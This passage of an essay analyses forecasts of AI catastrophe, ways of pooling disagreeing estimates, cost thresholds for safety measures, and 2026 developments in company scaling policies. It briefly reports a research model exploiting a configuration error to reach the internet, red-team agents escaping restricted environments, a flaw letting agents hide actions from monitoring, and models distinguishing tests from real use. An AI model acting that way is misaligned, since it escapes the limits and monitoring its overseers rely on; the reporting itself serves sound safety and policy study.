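Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four results are far from independent, because better language models improve all four, so multiplying the ratios between the columns gives too high a likelihood ratio, about 65 in the experts' favour. If a single surprise lay behind all four, the ratio would be nearer 3, which would raise an undecided person's trust in the experts on AI progress from 50 to 75 percent. The results also concern only the speed of progress, and Barnett's lost bet showed that someone can be wrong about that and keep the same view of the danger.

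Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts had also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture as superforecasters, and both forecasts were far too high. The experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

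Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Results on such questions are weak evidence of who can foresee a break with the past, which is what the two camps disagree about.

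The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. Sceptics therefore can't claim that the better forecasters are less worried, and concerned people can't claim the opposite. But a real link could still exist, because a score based on a few dozen related questions contains a lot of luck. A standard formula shows the effect:

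observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If it is 20 percent, a true correlation of 0.3 shows up as 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people and no true link, the measured correlation would fall between −0.15 and 0.15 about 95 percent of the time. Since 0.13 is within that range, the tournament could easily have missed a moderate link.

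More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The results will help measure forecasting skill more accurately, but anyone relying on that measure will still have to assume that skill over eight years carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

### The case against using the numbers at all

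If track records can't identify the better forecasters, perhaps nobody's estimate deserves weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give these estimates no weight, though they don't object to researchers or companies making them. Their reason is that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them, and forecasters have no justification to offer.

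An insurer can justify a driver's premium by pointing to accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can justify an estimate of the risk of a large asteroid impact, even though none has occurred in recorded history, because physics connects the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones. We have no comparable theory for AI, so a forecast rests on the forecaster's judgement, backed at best by a track record. But a good record on elections would not make anyone believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land within a year.

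Scoring rules such as the Brier score barely penalise forecasters who overestimate rare events. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1 percent, which is 10,000 times too high. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, the error worsens the forecaster's score by an average of 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002 points. Saying 65 percent on an ordinary question when the true chance is 70 percent worsens it by 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 points. Saying 70 percent instead of 65 on that one question would therefore offset 25 of the huge overestimates.

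Narayanan and Kapoor use a hypothetical example to show how hard it is to detect that a forecaster overestimates very small probabilities. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Assuming the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

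These totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters predict different events, so one may get easier questions. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. The two disagree only on the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1 percent, so a tournament could ask just those, which would be laborious but possible. It would show who exaggerates rare risks in general, but the objection about reference classes would still apply to AI.

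The logarithmic score heavily penalizes the opposite mistake, and the penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. Under this score, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5 percent. That may look inflated, but it is the person's actual probability of the event. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they infer that unsure forecasters do best to report the high end of their range.

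They also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to enter AI safety or take up forecasting, and this argument has more support. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes its report as saying that 42 percent of the tournament's experts and 9 percent of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Another commenter points out that when the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who have thought about the subject or are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody in the exchange could cite a test of it.

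Two readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made good replies. One noted that people who consider the risk unknowable can't be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a principle about legitimate government and doesn't show that the risk is low. The other reader asked what forecasters assume about people's response when they estimate the risk. An astronomer can estimate how dangerous an asteroid would be if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Two people who agree about the technology may therefore give estimates of 5 and 20 percent because only the first expects a strong response.

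Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommended that anyone who does use the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts usually forecast worse. Results since then don't support that advice. On the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on questions about AI.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* takes the objection further and calls these probabilities unfalsifiable, on the grounds that a 30 percent estimate allows for both survival and catastrophe, so neither outcome could show that it was wrong.

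No single day can refute a 30 percent forecast of rain either, but rain forecasts can be scored over many days, and extinction offers no such series. The Cosmos Institute also overstates the case when it claims that no outcome could decide between 95 and 50 percent. If both numbers refer to extinction by 2040, survival until then has a probability of 5 percent under the first and 50 percent under the second. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of 10, though that evidence would arrive late. The essay's preferred claims, such as predictions that a given training method will produce deceptive behaviour, can fail sooner. Researchers need those claims, but after testing ten of them, they still have to judge what the results imply about catastrophe.

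### Splitting one number into three

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the hidden sides. Someone asked for a single number might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars.

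Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The quantities then follow:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives a Belief of 1/6, a Plausibility of 4/6 and a probability of 1/3. Lohn shows that two people could have the same Belief in an AI catastrophe but probabilities that differ by a factor of 250.

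| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These two would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. Lohn has not shown that the real camps are like this, since nobody asked them the necessary questions. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

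Those questions take little effort to ask and could reveal a lot. The numbers are less dependable. If the concerned person in the table lowered the weight they gave to evidence against catastrophe from 0.15 to 0.05 percent, their probability would double from 25 to 50 percent, and nobody can weigh evidence that finely. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them.

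### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Even a forecaster with a well-defined opinion has little reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters according to how well they predict other skilled forecasters. The organisers divide people with good records into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. If the median is 2 percent, a prediction of 3 percent has a squared distance of 0.01², or 0.0001, and a prediction of 5 percent has 0.03², or 0.0009. The organisers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, even when the question is about 2100 or a catastrophe that the forecasters might not survive.

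The method works only if forecasters expect each other to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always researches carefully, and that careful research leads to the same answer for anyone who does it, the other two have to do the research as well to win.

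That last assumption is hard to accept for forecasts of AI risk. Experts and superforecasters spent months on the question and came to very different answers, so extra effort doesn't reliably produce agreement.

Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three conditions. People who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, finds this promising but notes that the experiment differed from the proposed method. The reciprocal scoring group predicted the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters rather than one another's, and may have assumed that the superforecasters were close to the truth. Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods for eliciting opinions that nobody can check,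 and considers the evidence for them too weak to recommend using any of them yet.

A forecaster with private knowledge may also have a reason to leave it out of a forecast. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in a language few people read, and their remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰). Large teams would not help with confidential results inside an AI company, which the other team has almost no chance of finding.

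The most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can reward a shared error. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, but both groups have a median of 1 percent because they rely on the same misleading precedent. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10 percent but knows what the others think maximises their prize by saying 1 percent. Everyone who does so gets a perfect score for an answer that is ten times too low. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are rarely biased, so others gain nothing by expecting bias from them. But those records come from ordinary questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reciprocal scoring can't supply the missing reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect later forecasts to move towards the tournament's published medians, in which case agreement might increase without any new evidence.

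The same weakness makes one of the tournament's results hard to interpret. The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that those most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Worried people may have poorer judgement, but the result may also reflect many people's assumption that others think as they do. If the typical forecast is 1 percent, someone who makes this assumption and puts the risk at 1 percent will predict the group perfectly, while someone who makes it and puts the risk at 20 percent will predict the group badly, whatever the true risk is.

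Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for nearer-term questions, such as which policy would save more lives, where skilled people share enough knowledge to expect similar answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a huge number of lives in expectation.

### Disagreement between equals

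Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging it. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreement between ideal peers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) states that, under this theorem, rational people who start from identical priors must assign the same probability to a claim if their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge. Their probabilities are common knowledge if each person knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

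Suppose Maya and Tom both start at 50 percent. Maya sees private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 80 percent. Tom sees separate evidence with a ratio of 1/2 and moves to 33 percent. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The combined ratio is 4 × 1/2, or 2, so both move to 67 percent, which is higher than the 57 percent midpoint of their earlier views. If Tom's evidence had also had a ratio of 4, both would have gone from 80 to 94 percent, because each would have learned of independent evidence on the same side.

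The result depends on the shared starting point. If Tom had started at 1 percent, the combined evidence would take him only to 2 percent, while Maya would still reach 67 percent. They could be perfectly rational, hide nothing and remain 65 points apart. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic and add that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. The dispute over AI has both problems, since the two camps start from different priors and can't easily convey all their reasons.

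In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues write that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and faced little risk of being embarrassed by an outcome soon. Poor communication may have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a response, and another commenter put the dropout rates at 51 percent among experts and 19 percent among superforecasters. But participants in the later adversarial collaboration had regular video calls and changed their forecasts little more, so better communication would probably not have closed the gap.

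Even when peers can't share everything behind their estimates, there is a case for meeting halfway that doesn't depend on Aumann's theorem. Suppose two equally experienced nurses count a patient's pulse, and one gets 72 while the other gets 90. Before comparing counts, each would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. The nurse who got 72 can't favour that count just because it is hers. Similarly, a sceptic who regards a concerned forecaster as a peer can't dismiss the forecaster's 20 percent merely for being too high, because whether it is too high is what they disagree about.

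People who defend standing firm reply that evidence doesn't change when someone misreads it. If the first nurse counted correctly, she still has good reason to believe 72 even though her colleague made a mistake. An answer can also reveal that its author has made a mistake. If the colleague had reported 400, the first nurse would not have settled on the midpoint of 236. Standing firm also helps outsiders, because if all forecasters move to the group's average before they speak, outsiders can't tell how many of them reached that view independently.

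Meeting halfway is the better policy when there is independent reason to think two forecasters are equally reliable. Near-equal scores on short-range questions are weak evidence of equal reliability about AI catastrophe, because those scores showed no link with views on long-run risk. But neither side has shown that it is more reliable, and a forecaster who stands firm should be able to name a mistake in the other side's reasoning that a neutral person would recognise. Meeting halfway can hide independent information, but forecasters can easily prevent this by publishing both their own reading of the evidence and their estimate after allowing for other people's views.

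Allowing for the chance that the other side is right changes a sceptic's estimate proportionally far more than a concerned person's. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12 percent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the right figure is 20 percent. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.1 percent, which is nearly 18 times as high. A concerned person at 20 percent who gives the sceptic's figure the same 10 percent chance goes down only to about 18 percent. Sceptics may answer that their 0.12 percent already includes the chance that they are wrong. That is consistent only if they see at most a 0.6 percent chance that 20 percent is right, because 0.6 percent of 20 percent is 0.12 percent.

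### Two ways to pool the same numbers

An undecided person may simply want to combine the two camps' views into one estimate. The median forecasts at the end of the adversarial collaboration were 0.12 percent among sceptics and 20 percent among the concerned. Their average is

(0.12 + 20) / 2 = 10.06 percent

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, so

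√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173

These odds convert to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or 1.7 percent. Giving the same two opinions equal weight can therefore produce a risk of about 1 in 10 or about 1 in 59, depending on the averaging method.

The average is correct if one camp has the right figure and each is equally likely to be that camp. If one camp's figure is 20 percent and the other's is close to zero, the overall risk is about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds suits forecasters who estimate the same quantity from the same evidence and miss by similar factors in each direction. If the right figure is 2 percent, and one forecaster's odds are ten times too high and another's ten times too low, they will say 16.9 and 0.2 percent. The geometric mean recovers the 2 percent, while the average gives 8.6 percent.

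The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose both camps accept an observation with a likelihood ratio of 4. The geometric mean gives 6.5 percent in either order, while the average gives 25 percent if the forecasts are updated first and 31 percent if they are pooled first.

Extreme forecasts can distort both the average and the geometric mean. If the sceptic moved from 0.12 to 0.0001 percent, the average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7 to 0.05 percent. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, however worried everyone else was. The average, however, can stay high because of one high forecast, even if all the other forecasters become far more confident that the danger is small.

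Trusting one camp more than the other doesn't remove the difference either. The table shows both results for several weights on the concerned view. The geometric version multiplies the logarithm of each camp's odds by that camp's weight and adds the products.

| Weight on the concerned view | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

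With equal weights, switching from the geometric mean to the average multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 6.5, the same effect as an observation with a likelihood ratio of 6.5. The Olympiad gold medal had a likelihood ratio of 2 based on the odds in Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet, and about 3.7 based on the two groups' forecasts in the tournament. Both ratios concern the speed of progress rather than the danger. The choice of rule for combining forecasts can therefore outweigh years of ordinary evidence, yet it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technicality.

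The same choice arises when one person is unsure about several steps in an argument. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent and argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates finds it more likely than not that the risk in our world is below 3 percent, which could be true even if the overall probability were much higher. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 20 percent, there is a 75 percent chance that it is 1 percent or less, but the overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the four, 5.3 percent.

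When two forecasts are close, their average and the geometric mean of their odds nearly agree. For Lohn's example of two experts at 15 and 20 percent, these are 17.5 and 17.4 percent. But Lohn also considers experts who bring independent evidence, and then the combined forecast can fall outside the range of the two. If the experts' remaining 85 and 80 percent count as evidence against catastrophe, one rule gives 4.2 percent. If they count as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32 percent.

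The 4.2 percent comes from multiplying the two experts' odds, which assumes that both started at 50 percent and then found evidence that lowered their estimates. If both had started at 1 percent, their estimates of 15 and 20 percent would each reflect strong evidence of danger, and combining that evidence would give 81 percent. An estimate alone doesn't show what probability its author started from, or how much of the evidence two authors share.

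Adding more forecasters helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. Bostrom and colleagues note that the classic argument for trusting the average of a crowd assumes uncorrelated errors. If n people's errors have the same standard deviation s, and any two errors have a correlation of c, then

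standard deviation of the average's error = s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

If each forecaster's error has standard deviation s, the error in a simple average of 80 forecasts has standard deviation 0.11s when the individual errors are uncorrelated, and 0.71s when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, adding more forecasters with the same correlation would barely reduce the error. Forecasters who have read the same essays and published medians may well have errors that are this correlated. Anyone who reports a pooled risk should therefore include the individual forecasts, their weights and the rule for combining them, so that readers who trust the forecasters differently can calculate their own answer.

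## Deciding while the disagreement is still open

The two ways of pooling the camps' forecasts put the risk at about 10 percent or at 1.7 percent, and no result due in the next few years is likely to show which is nearer the truth. Governments and companies have to make decisions in the meantime, but for some of those decisions it doesn't matter which camp is right.

### When both camps should act

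Suppose a measure costs C and cuts the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fraction f. If the catastrophe would cost L, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × f × L, and it is worth taking if

p × f × L > C

Dividing by f × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays for itself:

threshold = C / (f × L)

Suppose L is $1,000 trillion, roughly nine years of the world's present output. Suppose also that a programme of independent testing costs $2 billion and cuts the risk by 1 percent of its size, while a long halt in training the largest models costs $5 trillion, mostly in delayed benefits, and cuts the risk by 10 percent. The table shows what each measure is worth to the median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the 2023 study.

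| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented at 0.12% | Loss prevented at 20% | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $2 billion | $12 billion | $2 trillion | 0.02% |
| Halt | $5 trillion | $120 billion | $20 trillion | 5% |

Both forecasters should pay for the testing, because both estimates are above the 0.02 percent threshold. They should disagree about the halt, because its threshold lies between their estimates. An undecided person who averages the two forecasts would order the halt, but would not if they took the geometric mean of the odds instead.

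One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that the policy response to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". That is true of any measure with a threshold below 1 percent, such as the testing, but not of the halt, even if we apply the same L to that smaller disaster.

People can also agree on p but disagree about f. Barnett thought a pause would hardly reduce the risk. Someone who accepts the 20 percent but thinks the halt would cut it by only a hundredth would value the halt at $2 trillion and refuse to pay $5 trillion. If a halt would let a less careful developer take the lead, f could be negative, and a higher estimate of the risk would then make the halt look worse.

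### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

A common objection to this rule is that a large enough L can justify anything. At Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, the testing programme prevents an expected loss of only $2 million, so it isn't worth $2 billion. But counting all the people who might live in future could make L 10,000 times larger. The expected loss prevented would then be $20 billion, which is more than the programme's cost.

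Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a huge reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good deal. People should not fully follow a rule that lets anyone win any argument by naming a bigger number.

The objection doesn't apply to the case for testing at 0.12 percent (about 1 in 830), with the loss limited to nine years of output. It is much stronger against arguments for expensive measures that combine a tiny probability with the value of the whole future. At such probabilities, it is hard to know whether a measure lowers or raises the risk, and if it raises the risk, the same enormous L multiplies the damage.

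### Acting early or waiting

A government that can't decide about the halt could wait for better evidence. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the choice between acting now and waiting the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake is worse.

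Suppose a government puts the risk at 8 percent and expects news within a year. There is a 25 percent chance that the news will raise its estimate to 26 percent and a 75 percent chance that the news will lower it to 2 percent. If the government orders the halt now, it prevents an expected loss of $8 trillion at a cost of $5 trillion, a net gain of $3 trillion. If it waits, it will order the halt only after its estimate rises, when the net gain would be $21 trillion. A 25 percent chance of that is worth $5.25 trillion, so waiting looks better.

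This assumes that the halt will still work a year later. Let q be the chance that alarming news arrives too late. The value of waiting is then

0.25 × (1 − q) × $21 trillion

This falls below $3 trillion once q is above 43 percent. The government therefore needs to estimate both the size of the risk and how likely the evidence is to arrive before the point of no return. That evidence may also be unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

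David Collingridge described an older dilemma of this kind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, people couldn't have known what cars would do to cities, and by the time it was obvious, millions lived in suburbs they could reach only by car. The same problem arises in Kokotajlo's scenario, where too many people profit from AI for politicians to slow it down.

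Collingridge worried about the technology becoming entrenched, while Bengio and colleagues also worry that early rules will. In Collingridge's dilemma, late correction is difficult but usually possible, whereas nobody can correct an existential catastrophe. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that favours rules with an expiry date and counts against releasing a model's weights, which a developer can't recall.

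### Promises that evidence triggers

Another option is for a company or government to name a capability in advance, along with the response it will require if a model develops it. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below a named threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the company had put stronger safeguards in place.

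People on both sides of the disagreement may accept such a promise, because those who doubt that the capability will arrive don't expect to pay for the response. In the 2023 study, the median estimate of the chance that an evaluator would find AI able to survive on its own was 1 percent among sceptics and 25 percent among concerned participants. If the promised response costs $500 billion, its expected cost is $5 billion using the sceptics' median estimate and $125 billion using the concerned participants' estimate.

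The response must also be worth its cost at the sceptic's later estimate of the risk, or a trigger cannot win the sceptic's agreement. After such a finding, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1 percent. A response that cuts the risk by a tenth would then prevent an expected loss of $1 trillion, twice its cost. At today's estimate it would prevent only $120 billion, so this sceptic can reasonably reject it now and promise it for later. The $5 trillion halt would still fail, because 1 percent is below the threshold at which it is worth its cost.

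### What became of the promises in 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A new version dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding.

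Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that if it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The other reason was that Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and any promise is weaker when its maker also decides when it takes effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have required expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

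People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the old policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. A commenter on the same piece recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic's employees called it an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Williams and Freund say that the exception was in a footnote and that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding. They still came to see the new version fairly positively, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but competitors who don't slow down were always the most likely obstacle to a pause, so the old promise was weakest when people most needed it.

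The rewrite also changed one of the thresholds. Previously, a model met it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. To meet the threshold in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), either models must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly results in large part from automated research. By the policy's definition, if ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

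On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

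Using a forecast makes sense here, because benchmark results reveal faster research only after the research is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Zinner, the material they could not share included forecasts for future models.

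The response Anthropic had promised was also modest. It planned to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security projects, and to assess its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings for outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company had finished another planned item, a better internal method for finding jailbreaks, a month before it declared the threshold met. The policy recommends far more for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing this unilaterally. After the declaration, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

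In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's own Critical threshold for cyber capability. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI responded to the finding by limiting who could use the dangerous abilities, but it did not withhold the model.

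OpenAI stopped training later that month because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, not because a threshold had been crossed. During the pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

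Useful evidence emerged within eleven days, but OpenAI itself decided when it had enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

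### Buying time

At the end of November, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

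In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from the technology. But he wants development to be slow enough for safety work to keep up, and he proposes a law that would limit its speed and require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside the companies.

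One of those limits applies to AI that helps build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 percent and a 90-day wait by at most half. The actual delay would be smaller because older models could keep helping.

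In the calculation about waiting, delaying AI development is valuable if it lowers q, the chance that alarming news comes too late. A delay gives researchers more time to study existing models and governments more time to prepare a response. But if only stronger models can provide the decisive evidence, slowing their development postpones the evidence along with the danger. The delay then helps only if people use the time for work such as repairing security flaws or setting up inspections.

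Critics see several drawbacks to Amodei's plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that it makes the regulator a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Others point to Google, which released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. Every month of delay would also postpone any medical benefits of AI, which Amodei says are the reason he entered the field.

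Neither a voluntary delay nor a law answers both the complaint about regulators and the complaint about rivals. A voluntary delay needs no regulator but leaves rivals free to continue, while a law would bind American rivals but would give officials more power. Neither would bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at six to 12 months at most, so a six-week delay by every American company would use up more than a tenth of it. Whether that is too much depends on how likely the delay is to prevent a catastrophe, which is the original disagreement.

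### What both camps would support anyway

Some measures do not require such agreement. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three AI 2027 authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, join Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, to list what they all accept. The essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

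They all think that alignment is unsolved and that present systems are often misaligned in ways that tests miss. They would therefore fund alignment research, treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

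They would also require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test models during and after training. Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers would get more protection. Governments would build the expertise to follow the industry, and would watch for companies that secretly use AI to speed up their own research. Both groups generally want AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about its strengths and faults by using it.

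Like the testing programme in the first example, many of these measures could be worthwhile even if the risk is as low as a sceptic thinks. Audits and disclosure also make it more likely that alarming evidence will surface in time. Amodei's proposals for independent tests and evaluators fit with the list, which includes no limit on the speed of development and no threshold at which it must stop.

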